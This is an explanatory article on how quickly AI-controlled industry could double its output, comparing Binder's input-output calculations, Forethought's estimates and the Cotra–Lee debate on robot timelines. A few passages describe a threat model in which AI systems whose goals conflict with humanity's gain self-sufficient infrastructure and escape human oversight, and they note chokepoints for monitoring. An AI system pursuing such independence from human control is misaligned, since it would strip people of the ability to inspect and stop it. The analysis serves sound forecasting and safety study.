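# How fast AI could automate mines, factories and construction, and whether human oversight could keep up

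## What an automated industrial build-out would be

In an automated industrial build-out, AI-controlled machines would build mines, factories, power plants and robots, with few or no people doing the work. This has not happened yet. Researchers are interested in the idea because industry today needs people to run its equipment, and AI that could do this work could let physical production grow far faster than it ever has.

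Suppose AI could run every machine in an iron mine, a steelworks that smelts the ore, and a factory that turns the steel into robots, down to the haul trucks and the tools that repair the furnace. The robots could then build a second mine, steelworks and robot factory. What would limit how fast more of these plants appear? And who would know what each new plant makes and be able to shut it down?

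### Why workers set the limit today

Machines have been taking over manual tasks since the Industrial Revolution without causing runaway growth. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) attribute this to machines and workers complementing each other. A firm that keeps buying machines for the same workforce gains less from each additional one. For example, a tenth excavator is worth little to a company with nine drivers.

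Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, argues in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that farms would probably lose well over 90% of their yield without machinery. Without people they would lose all of it, because the tractors and harvesters would sit idle. She thinks the same is true of every major sector of the economy.

The shortage of workers also affects how an economy uses its output. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, points out that consumption takes about four fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is his term for AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost.) He argues that extra factories would have no one to staff them. People also like to consume, so the labour shortage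 is surely not the whole reason for the low rate of reinvestment. But it does explain why a country cannot multiply its growth rate just by saving more.

### Machines that make machines

If AI could do the workers' jobs, robots would become one more industrial product, like trucks or turbines. Industry could put part of its output into new mines, furnaces and robots, which would increase its output for the next round of building. The limit on growth would then be how fast plant and machinery can reproduce themselves. Binder's longer series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, starts from this idea.

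An "industrial explosion" is accelerating growth in physical production, driven by automated factories that make more automated factories. This loop alone produces steady exponential growth, in which each doubling takes as long as the last. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its publisher describes as rough, attributes the acceleration to better technology. If technology makes robots twice as easy to build, their growth rate doubles too. Even without better technology, growth in the economy as a whole would speed up as the automated part went from a small share to most of the total.

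*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a machine, imagined by the mathematician John von Neumann, that builds a copy of itself. The machine is surrounded by spare parts and follows instructions on a tape. It picks up a part, checks it against the instructions, and throws it back if it is the wrong one. It joins the right parts together until it has a duplicate, then copies the tape into the duplicate and switches it on.

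A robot that assembles a copy of itself may still depend on someone else to supply the parts. In the extreme case, a robot could "reproduce" just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. So the test is how much the system has to bring in from outside. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume, the proceedings of a NASA summer study that sketched a self-copying factory for the Moon, calls this the problem of closure, meaning whether the system can provide all the materials, parts and assembly techniques that its own operation requires.

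Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) argue in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that nearly full closure is much easier to reach than full closure. The hardest things to make are mostly computer chips, which need heavy and very sophisticated equipment. In their plan, the lunar machines produce metals, plastics and simple electronic components for several generations before they produce a chip. The gap matters more as the industry grows, because a network that makes 95% of what it needs must import the other 5%, and those imports double whenever the network doubles. Metzger and colleagues calculate that within a few decades even something as light as chips would cost too much to launch from Earth. Human labour is a similar input to industry on Earth, since factories cannot make it themselves.

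Metzger and colleagues also avoid the word "self-replicator", because no real industry keeps all its parts in one place and copies the whole set at once. Instead, specialised sites supply one another. One laboratory with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, could provide the chips for every other site on the Moon. Forethought takes the same view of Earth, where a set of factories would copy itself, each making parts for machines that make parts for other machines.

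A network of factories cannot for long expand faster than its slowest essential plant, so a robot factory that can double in six months gains little if the chip plants need three years to double. A few sites on which everything else depends would be natural places to monitor the expansion or intervene in it, though there is no single building where an inspector could watch the copying happen.

### Three stages

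Forethought divides the process into stages, according to who or what does the physical work.

**AI directs human workers.** Workers wear cameras and sensors, and AI tells each of them what to do next while it coordinates the whole site. Cotra discusses a version with cameras and earpieces in a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). This stage could come early because it needs no significant new hardware. Forethought guesses that it could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office staff who move into manual jobs. That estimate looks high, because the best firms presumably owe some of their lead to having the best workers, in which case part of the gain is counted twice. Lee doubts that people would accept being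 directed in this way. The gain also comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

**AI runs robots.** Robots take over physical work task by task, and once people do none of it, machines can build more machines without human labor. Many of the early robots may be humanoids, whose arms and legs let them use workplaces designed for people, but they would probably not dominate for long. Binder expects self-driving excavators and cranes, and tools that bolt directly onto a robotic arm, since a drill needs a handle and trigger only if a hand holds it. Forethought expects this stage to lag behind the automation of office work. Recordings of physical tasks are scarce and expensive to collect, and even a perfect robot design would take years to reach production in the millions.

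**AI designs new kinds of machine.** Forethought has in mind nanotechnology, meaning very small devices that can build a wide range of structures. Small things copy themselves faster than large ones. Bacteria can double in hours, fruit flies in days and rats in about six weeks, and Forethought uses these figures as a guide to the fastest doubling that machines might ever reach. The analogy is loose, because a rat population doubles in six weeks only where something else produces its food. Metzger and colleagues point out more generally that every species depends on a vast number of others. The closure problem applies here too, and it makes this the most speculative of the stages.

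The stages need not happen in this order. Cotra thinks it plausible that very capable AI could direct laboratory research towards small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, reaching the last stage before ordinary robots have spread through industry.

### Growth, self-sufficiency and oversight

The growth rate, g, is continuous and annual, so the doubling time is ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by g. A rate of 0.7 means doubling in about a year.

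MacAskill and Moorhouse use a simple example to show how growth depends on the share of output used to build more factories. It starts with 100 automated factories, each able to build another like itself in two years. If all of them do so, there are 200 after two years and 3,200 after ten. If a quarter of the factories make other goods instead, there are 175 after two years, which is a growth rate of 0.28 and a doubling time of about two and a half years. After ten years there are about 1,640, roughly half as many as in the first case.

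Self-sufficient AI is a stricter idea than an industrial explosion. Cotra, who proposed the term as a milestone for forecasters, defines it as AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make the wafers into chips, build the buildings that house the chips and the power stations that run them, and keep all of it in repair. Industry could grow explosively well before that point, with people still filling some gaps. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure how replaceable the remaining human workers are.

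Human oversight means people's ability to know what a site is doing, judge whether that is acceptable, and stop or correct it. Any of these abilities can fail while the others remain. Inspectors may have full video of a chemical plant but not know what the process is for, or they may understand it perfectly but be unable to cut the power. At a staffed plant, workers provide much of this oversight in the course of their jobs, because the people who run the furnace see what it makes and can turn it off. Without those workers, somebody has to provide it deliberately. According to The Robot Report, the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, considers that AI-driven autonomy in today's factories already makes testing, validation and human oversight much more complex and also more necessary.

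### Where production stands

Factories were using five million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics (2026) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That is more than double the total seven years before, which is roughly consistent with Forethought's estimate that the last doubling of the world's robots took six years. At 9% a year, the next doubling would take eight years. The table shows yearly production, not the number in use, and is from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* by Denain and Rivière (2026), an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI.

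| Type of robot | Production in 2025 | Doubling time of yearly production, 2022–2025 trend | Main uses or buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months | research and marketing |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | about 81,000 | 10 months | inspection, security, surveillance |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years | electronics and car factories |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | about 3.5 years | mostly household vacuum cleaners |
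| Drones | about 16 million | about 2.7 years | mixed, with a recent military surge |

The arms, which do most of the manufacturing work in this list, have the slowest growth. The humanoid trend is the steepest, but it starts from almost nothing, and Denain and Rivière call it probably anomalous. The number of humanoids is also uncertain. The federation's first count was only about 7,000 sales in 2025. It leaves out consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), and covers only machines taller than 140 cm, according to the press release in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). Many of the buyers were research institutions, or companies that wanted the robots to generate training data for AI models. By either count, humanoids contribute almost nothing to industrial output so far.

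### The two disputes

Researchers disagree about how fast automated industry could grow and whether human oversight could keep up. The questions are connected because if the number of sites doubles and the number of inspectors stays the same, each site can be visited only half as often. But answering one question doesn't answer the other. People could still lose control of a slow build-out if hardly anyone understood the plants, and they might keep control of a fast one if inspection sped up along with construction.

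Binder, Forethought, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think a fully automated industry could double its output in about a year, or at most a few years. Lee thinks physical automation will take decades, because robots that are cheap, durable and easy to repair enough for the work are far from ready and would then take many more years to spread. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and worries that AI systems whose goals conflict with humanity's could do without people once they had their own mines, chip plants and power stations. A fourth view is that governments can set the pace, because every mine, factory and power line needs land and permits that a state can grant or refuse.

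## The case that automated industry could double in about a year

The case for annual doubling compares the plant and machinery that industry owns with how much more plant and machinery it could make in a year if it made nothing else. Forethought made a rough version of this comparison using national totals for American manufacturing, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* made it for 398 industries at once.

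### Two rough estimates

Forethought starts by comparing the value that American manufacturing adds in a year (its sales minus the materials and services it buys) with the value of the sector's plant and equipment. Its note gives these as $2.6 billion and $5.4 billion for 2022, but both should be in trillions, which leaves the ratio unchanged. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) lists $2.67 trillion of manufacturing value added for that year, and the bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025) lists $33.7 trillion of fixed assets for all private business, excluding housing.

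Dividing the value of manufacturing's capital (5.4) by the value it produces each year (2.6) shows that manufacturing takes 2.1 years to produce as much value as its capital is worth. Forethought treats this as a doubling time of about two years, which in effect assumes that every new machine sits idle until the whole second set is complete. If each machine starts work as soon as it is ready, the growth rate is 2.6 divided by 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and the doubling time is about 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital also wore out each year, the growth rate would drop to 0.40 and doubling would take 1.7 years.

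Forethought then adjusts its two-year estimate in both directions. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, and the estimate leaves out wages, which are very roughly half the cost of making physical capital. But automated factories could run day and night, and Forethought expects this to outweigh the cost of labour. Better management by AI might then shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which would bring the estimate to a year or less. Most of the reduction comes from this last factor, which is much less certain than the two totals.

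The other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought imagines a robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour, so its labour is worth $240,000 a year. At a cost of about $100,000, the robot would pay for itself in five months.

Forethought considers the five-month estimate too short for two reasons. First, the price of a robot today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the factories would have to double too, and this part of the price would rise about tenfold. Second, building a factory in weeks would cost far more than building it over a year or two. These corrections lengthen the estimate to between one and two years,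 but cheap AI engineering and management might then halve it.

Forethought gives this second method less weight. The method also values a robot's labour at $240,000, which holds only while robots are scarce. Millions of robots doing the same work would push down the price of that labour, so each robot would take longer to pay for itself even if robots were no harder to build. The note's estimates also differ slightly, with the main text putting the first doubling on the order of a year and the appendix ending with "a few years". The appendix mentions that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years, but those products could draw workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which an economy doubling as a whole could not do.

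### Counting what every industry needs

A total for manufacturing leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that supply the factories and would have to grow with them. Input-output tables, the official accounts of what each industry buys from the others, include these suppliers. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure.

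Binder uses the American tables for 2017. For every industry he works out three things, each per dollar of yearly output: the materials and services it uses up, the buildings and equipment it must own, and the part of that equipment that wears out in a year. Each set of figures forms a matrix, a grid with one row for every product and one column for every industry that uses it. If A is the grid for materials, B for capital and D for wear, and x lists the output of every industry, then an economy that reinvests everything must satisfy

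x = Ax + Dx + gBx

In this equation, industry uses up part of its output, replaces worn-out equipment with another part, and adds the rest to its capital, which grows at the rate g. Households get nothing and there is no foreign trade. The equation has one solution in which every industry produces something. In that solution, g is the fastest rate at which the economy can grow if it reinvests all its output, and x is the mix of industries that can sustain that rate. Economists often call this the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, who worked out how to find it.

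The growth rate of a made-up economy with only two industries can be worked out by hand. Suppose it takes 20 cents of materials to produce a dollar of materials, and 40 cents of materials to produce a dollar of machines. If the machine makers produce $100 of machines a year, the materials industry must produce $50 of materials, of which $40 goes to the machine makers and $10 goes back into making materials. Suppose also that the materials industry needs $2 of machines for each dollar of yearly output, and the machine makers need $1. The economy then owns $200 of machines, half in each industry. If a tenth of them wear out each year, $20 of the new machines replace old ones and the other $80 add to the total. Adding $80 to $200 is a growth rate of 0.4 a year, so with continuous compounding this economy doubles in 1.7 years.

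Running the machines for twice as many hours would halve the number needed for the same output. With $100 of machines, of which $10 wear out each year, the growth rate is 0.9 per year and the doubling time is nine months. The growth rate more than doubles because, in this example, machines wear out at the same rate however many hours they run.

The same calculation can include the cost of replacing workers with robots. If the original economy also needs $10 of robots, its capital rises to $210 and its growth rate falls only from 0.40 to 0.38, because the robots cost little compared with the furnaces and machine tools. If the robots cost ten times as much, capital rises to $300, growth falls to 0.23 and doubling takes three years.

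### From ten months to two years

Binder starts by assuming labour is free and then adds one cost at a time. The table shows the maximum annual growth rate after each step, for three ways of running the plants. He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, because robots could change tools and do maintenance faster than people, but equipment would still have to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

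| Cost added at each step | Plants run as today | Round the clock, with normal downtime | Round the clock, no downtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Dearer mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Allowing for normal downtime in factories that run around the clock lowers the growth rate from 0.85 to 0.59 and raises the doubling time from ten months to fourteen, without any consumption. Consumption then raises the doubling time to just over two years. "About a year" therefore assumes that factories run day and night and that all output is reinvested. With today's operating hours, doubling would take eighteen months without consumption and three years with it.

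The figures for longer hours also depend on how equipment ages. Binder assumes, as in the two-industry example, that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however many hours it runs. If wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would be about 0.025 lower for round-the-clock operation with normal downtime, and about 0.09 lower with no downtime. Neither correction changes the results much.

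He also repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using coarser tables with 45 industries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose data he considers unreliable. The rate for the United States is 0.54, compared with 0.61 using the detailed tables. The result is therefore unlikely to reflect a peculiarity of American accounts. However, the calculation does not cover China, the largest manufacturing country. When a reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked about China, Binder replied that he could not find reliable data, but would expect somewhat faster growth there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

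### How much robots and computing would cost

In Binder's central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and, working nearly all the time, replaces about four full-time workers who together earn about $280,000 a year. Industry therefore needs roughly ten cents' worth of robots for every dollar of yearly wages it no longer pays. The data centres that run the AI add another five cents. In the fastest-growing version of the economy, robot-making accounts for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, so including the cost of robots and computers lowers growth only from 0.85 to 0.79.

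If both cost ten times as much, the growth rate falls to 0.46 per year and the doubling time rises from about ten and a half months to eighteen. In his article for general readers, Binder writes that a tenfold increase would not affect the growth rate significantly. The effect in his figures is larger than that suggests, though the economy would still double far faster than any economy ever has.

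Computing is the less certain of the two costs. Binder uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) operations a second is plausibly enough to match a human brain. The plausible range spans four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase is not the worst case. Binder said a thousandfold increase could slow growth substantially, but he would not expect the slowdown to last long because the cost of running AI models keeps falling.

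### Mining, oil and electricity

A fast-growing economy uses up its best deposits and has to mine poorer ones, which need more machinery for each tonne of metal. Copper is the most important case. The average grade of mined ore has fallen from about 2% copper in 1900 to about 0.5% today. Halving the grade doubles the rock that must be crushed for each tonne of copper, so Binder assumes that the equipment needed per tonne rises in proportion to the rock.

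Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use. An economy with twice as much equipment would therefore need roughly as much new copper as people have mined in all of history, about 800 million tonnes. Binder estimates that mining that much would raise the equipment needed per tonne to 1.4 times today's level, and that an economy ten times as large would raise it to 3.3 times. By then, ore grades would be close to 0.1%. Below roughly that level, copper is thought not to form separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take a hundred to a thousand times as much energy.

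Even so, scarcer metals reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02. Most machinery is steel, iron ore is plentiful, and aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses if the cables and motors are somewhat larger.

Oil is the resource that would run short, because most of it is burned, while metal stays in the machines. Binder counts about 3,100 billion recoverable barrels, of which people have extracted roughly half. He estimates that a third of the extracted oil, about 500 billion barrels, went into building the capital that exists today. Doubling that capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion of the remaining 1,500 billion barrels, including fuel burned for other purposes during the build-out. An economy five times today's size would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion. One reader objected that commercial plants already turn coal and natural gas into liquid fuel, and Binder agreed that there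 are plenty of substitutes, so the limit applies only to today's production methods. Gas would last until the economy had grown eight- to tenfold and coal for much longer, but burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate.

An electric economy would avoid this problem but grow more slowly. Using costs projected for 2030, and before accounting for construction lags, Binder calculates a growth rate of 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the power and 0.45 if solar panels with four-hour batteries do, compared with 0.79 for today's fuels. Binder agreed with a reader who wrote that four hours of storage is not nearly enough for reliable solar power.

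The mining and energy row of Binder's summary table is therefore too favourable to an economy that gives up fossil fuels. It represents both poorer ores and the switch to clean power by doubling the capital needed for mining and fuel. This gives a growth rate of 0.70 a year, while the direct calculations give 0.45 to 0.50. If construction lags reduced the solar figure by the same proportion as they reduce 0.70, growth would be about 0.38 a year and doubling would take 22 months. Binder's later article also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to two years than one.

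### Waiting and consuming

A half-built factory produces nothing, and the faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting. Binder assumes that materials wait a month on average before they become working equipment and six months before they become a working building. Builders add materials gradually, so a six-month average wait corresponds to about a year of construction. These lags lower the growth rate from 0.70 to 0.59. Longer waits would slow growth more. In a simpler case without depletion or equipment lags, an average wait of two years for buildings reduces the rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

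For consumption, Binder uses the economist Frank Ramsey's model of how much a society should save:

g = (g<sub>max</sub> − ρ) / η

Here g<sub>max</sub> is the maximum growth rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. Estimates of η run from about 1 to 2. If η is 2 and ρ is close to zero, people reinvest half of output and the economy grows at half its maximum rate. A serious risk of catastrophe would raise ρ, because people who doubt they will see the future have less reason to save for it.

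In a simpler illustration in Binder's article, an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. That implies a maximum growth rate of about 0.83 per year, if all output were reinvested. After accounting for lags, he reaches a maximum of 0.59, at which reinvesting half of output would mean doubling in 28 months. He expects competition between companies and between countries to keep reinvestment high.

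One reader asked who would buy all this output, since people today make things because somebody eventually wants them. Another answered that whoever controlled the AI could spend without limit on an arms race, or on remaking the world to suit an ideology. Industry could therefore keep expanding without consumers, but, as the first reader replied, such scenarios are not a normal extension of today's economy.

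### What the fastest-growing economy would make

At the maximum growth rate, industry would mostly make things used to produce other things. Construction would grow from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%, and basic metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. Binder warns against taking these shares literally, since prices would change as the economy shifted, but the shift towards heavy industry is very large. Today's economy is far from this mix, and in his model of the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first doubling takes about five years even if all suitable investment goes into the automated sector.

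An industry that accounts for a small share of output may still be unable to expand as fast as the rest. One commenter suspected that advanced computer chips would be the main bottleneck, because chipmaking is complex and its equipment takes a long time to deliver. Binder replied that chipmaking uses only a small share of physical capital, and that an economy can make up for long lead times by giving the industry more capacity. He conceded that he had not looked into it in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector.

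The method is limited because its tables average all the plants in an industry together, so a plant that makes the most advanced chips can end up in the same column as one that makes much simpler components. The tables are also in dollars, and an extra billion dollars may not buy a machine that only one company knows how to make. The maximum growth rate is therefore best read as the pace that today's production could sustain if every industry could expand in proportion.

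### Faster production methods

The calculation so far uses the production methods of 2017, which companies chose for an economy with expensive workers and low interest rates. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates how fast the economy could grow using methods suited to cheap robots, without any new technology. He gets a maximum growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, which means the economy could double in four to eight months.

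He is most confident about removing whatever exists only for people. A mine without workers needs no canteen or payroll department, and its trucks need no cabs. This change alone gives a growth rate of 0.88 per year, or a doubling time of about nine and a half months. The figure includes construction lags, but it assumes no regulatory delay and that every project matches the fastest demonstrated building times.

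Three other changes bring the rate to about 1.3 or 1.4, and each is harder to support.

- **Better management.** The most productive tenth of plants in a typical industry make at least 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI could close about a third of the relevant spread, the part that research links to management, research spending, information technology and education. The studies do not show whether better plants mainly save labour, which would help little once labour is cheap, or also save materials and equipment.
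- **Shorter-lived equipment.** A machine built to last 30 years makes little sense in an economy that doubles every year, because the economy would be a billion times larger by the time it wore out. Something cheaper and flimsier would do. But the limits on how far each kind of equipment could go are engineering estimates by the AI model Claude, and Binder says that no empirical figures lie behind them.
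- **More labour, less machinery.** Robots would do a worker's job for roughly 8% of today's wage, so factories could use more labour and fewer specialised machines. Economists have measured this kind of substitution when wages change a little. Binder has to extend their results to a collapse in the price of labour.

He also tests the last idea against American input-output tables, which go back to 1947. The growth rate they imply if labour were free has more than halved since then. Companies spent those decades replacing workers with machinery, which raised output per worker but also the capital used for each dollar of output. A 1947 steel mill, with more workers and less equipment, would be the better choice if robots could do the work cheaply.

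Binder therefore lets a computer program choose the cheapest method for each product from five years. Only 97 of the 398 industries make goods similar enough to compare. Using just the goods he can measure in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removing what exists only for people, he gets a growth rate of 1.12 and a doubling time of about seven and a half months. With all 97 industries, better management and shorter-lived equipment, the rate rises to between 1.69 and 1.84, and the doubling time falls to about four and a half to five months. The shortest doubling times in his range therefore depend on the more speculative steps. He has not recalculated the effects of resource depletion for these methods, and consumption would slow growth here too.

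### Would growth speed up?

For growth to keep speeding up, factories and robots must become easier to make. Forethought estimates how quickly this might happen using learning curves, which relate a product's cost to the number ever made.

Research cited by Forethought suggests that costs across American industry as a whole halve after production has doubled about 3 times. Chemicals take between 1 and 10 doublings, and computer hardware and similar goods take between 1 and 2.5. Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, is an extreme case at 0.2. The only figure for robots is 1 doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data. Forethought concludes that the number of robots would probably double between 1 and 5 times before their growth rate doubled.

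Suppose the number of robots doubles every year at first, and the growth rate doubles after every third doubling. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months and the three after that take nine months. After five and a quarter years there would be 512 times as many robots, and each further doubling would take six weeks or less.

This depends on treating a fall in cost as an equal rise in the speed of self-copying, and the American record since 1947 gives reason to doubt that. Over those seventy years, companies learned a great deal and many goods became much cheaper, but the growth rate that industry could have reached with free labour fell. Companies were trying to save labour, so they might learn different things in an economy with cheap robots. Even so, the historical curves do not measure the kind of progress that an industrial explosion needs. Forethought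 also notes that if factories or other machinery improved more slowly than robots, they would hold back the whole process.

Forethought's most extreme calculation extends the learning curves until the number of robots reaches the limit of the Earth's energy supply. It supposes that 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power 10<sup>14</sup> humanoids using 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as anyone has made so far. By then, the robots would be doubling every few days on the slowest curve, every few hours on the middle one, and in under a second on the fastest. No factory could copy itself in under a second, so the calculation mainly shows how unreliable these curves become when extended over nine orders of magnitude.

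### Doubling in weeks or days

Forethought also argues for very short doubling times by comparing industry with fruit flies and rats, but the comparison is weak because animals need food that something else produces. Duckweed, a small floating plant, is a better comparison because it makes its own food from sunlight. A commenter on Forethought's note raised it after another reader argued that robots could not double faster than solar panels repay the energy used to make them, which today takes about a year. Duckweed can double within days, so physics does not require a solar collector to take a year to repay the energy used to make it. But duckweed is still only a plant, and in the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder notes that even the fastest-growing algae, which double every couple of hours, cannot generate electricity or carry energy over long distances.

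Binder instead estimates how fast a power system could copy itself. Some of the solar panels he considers are little more than thin plastic film, held to the ground with steel staples. They last one year instead of twenty-five because they leave out most of the material in an ordinary panel, which is there to survive decades of weather. In about ten days, this system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would generate as much energy as it took to make. After adding the factories that make the parts and the time they take to build, he finds the power supply could double in about sixteen days.

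This is much better evidence than the comparison with rats, since Binder lists the mass of every layer and the energy needed to make it. But it is still only a design on paper. Nobody yet makes the required solar cells at scale, and tests of one catalyst in the batteries have lasted only hundreds of hours, but it would have to work for a year.

Fast-growing power would not be enough to double the whole economy in weeks, either. With current fuels and methods, but without equipment that exists only for people, Binder calculates a maximum growth rate of 1.15 per year before accounting for construction lags. Making all energy free raises it only to about 1.5, which means doubling in five and a half months, because steelworks and machine-tool factories then limit growth. Doubling in weeks would require an equally radical redesign of every other essential industry, and Binder thinks that robots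 and computer chips could prove harder to speed up than energy.

### Assuming full automation

These estimates all assume an economy in which AI and robots already do all the necessary work in mines, factories, power plants and construction, at a reasonable cost. Binder's calculation requires that the research that makes robot workers possible is finished, but not that AI can replace doctors or babysitters, because an economy can build steelworks without them. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen, and he accepts that they may be right.

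Some economists, including Jones and Tonetti in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), model the economy as a chain whose weak links hold back the rest. Binder replies that a few tasks that still needed people would delay rapid growth but not prevent it. If people still had to do one task in twenty, workers could move to it from the other nineteen, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if the remaining task accounts for about a twentieth of all labour and the workers who move can learn to do it.

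The input-output tables cannot be used to test either condition. They record what industries bought in 2017, which helps in estimating how quickly automated industry might expand, but not whether or when a robot will be able to maintain a blast furnace. Binder says no one knows whether AI able to do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

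## The case that physical automation will take decades

Timothy B. Lee has reported on delivery robots and driverless cars for years, and his main conclusion is that machines spread far more slowly than a good demonstration suggests. He expects the same of the robots that would run mines and factories. Some economists are also sceptical of very fast growth, because they think output depends on whichever tasks improve most slowly. Others point out that organisations rarely change as quickly as the technology they use.

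### Two forecasts

In their debate for *Asterisk* magazine, Cotra and Lee forecast when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that it could maintain and multiply its own machinery if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

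Part of this gap arises because Cotra's forecast covers more than ordinary robots. It includes the possibility that very capable AI invents small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, and she finds it hard to argue that the probability is very low. Lee agrees that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find some way to do this, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares robots with aircraft, which outperform birds in some respects, though nobody can build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Steel and plastic may also have no equivalent to the way human bodies heal when cut.

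Lee's fifty-year forecast is for self-sufficiency, which an industrial explosion would not require, so fast growth could begin sooner. He thinks AI could direct workers through cameras and earpieces at least a decade before robots can affordably do everything people do.

### Machines that worked years before they spread

About six years before the debate, Lee visited George Mason University in Virginia to see Starship's delivery robots, which were boxes on wheels that carried lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still rare in most places. Lee isn't sure why, but he suspects that the company had to make them more reliable and easier to repair, still needed people to maintain them, and earned little from each delivery.

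King (2026) later reported, in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation*, that Starship had served more than 60 campuses and was moving its 1,200 robots to cities. Starship Technologies (2026) described this as a shift towards supermarket chains and hot food. The move fits Lee's suspicion about thin profits, though Starship may have left a decent market for a better one.

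Driverless taxis took even longer. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software already handled 99% of situations correctly, and people tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99%. That required cutting mistakes by a factor of 100, and nobody could tell how long it would take.

Now that the cars work, Waymo plans to expand quickly. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reported in October that the company had 4,000 vehicles and wanted 20,000 by the end of 2027, which means doubling the fleet about every six months. Waymo also needs things besides cars, such as teleoperators, who help from a distance (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). In September, it gave about 357,000 rides a week in California, but nearly half of the miles its cars drove there were without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty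 Miles Are Piling Up*).

If Waymo meets its target, its taxis will be evidence for Lee's view of how long it takes to make a machine reliable, but not for Lee's view of how long the machine then takes to spread. Humanoid robots might spread more slowly than the taxis, because Waymo can fit its sensors and computers to vans that an existing industry makes. Binder replies that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, so carmakers' production methods should carry over.

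### From one good robot to a hundred million

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first humanoid with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion that are affordable and easy to repair. Cotra asked him whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed the bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. He accepted that manufacturing becomes fairly predictable once it starts to scale up.

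If production doubled every year from the roughly 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, the total built would pass 100 million in 12 years and a billion in 15, which is within Lee's range. Cotra and Lee therefore disagree less about how fast production can grow than about when to start counting the doublings. Cotra thinks today's humanoids mainly lack good software, so the ones factories already make could become useful once it improves. Lee thinks the bodies, and especially the hands, are not good enough yet.

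He also worries about durability. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every week would never pay for itself.

The made-up economy with two industries, which makes $100 of machines a year, illustrates how much it matters how long robots last. Its growth rate was 0.38 when it had $10 of robots among its $210 of equipment and a tenth of everything wore out each year. If the robots lasted only one year, the growth rate would fall to 0.33, and if they lasted three months, it would fall to 0.19. If they lasted six weeks, the economy would shrink, because replacing the robots and other worn-out equipment would take more machines than it makes. The economy could therefore grow even if robots didn't last as long as people do, but not if they lasted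 only a few weeks. The example also exaggerates the cost of breakdowns, since a robot with a worn motor needs only a new motor.

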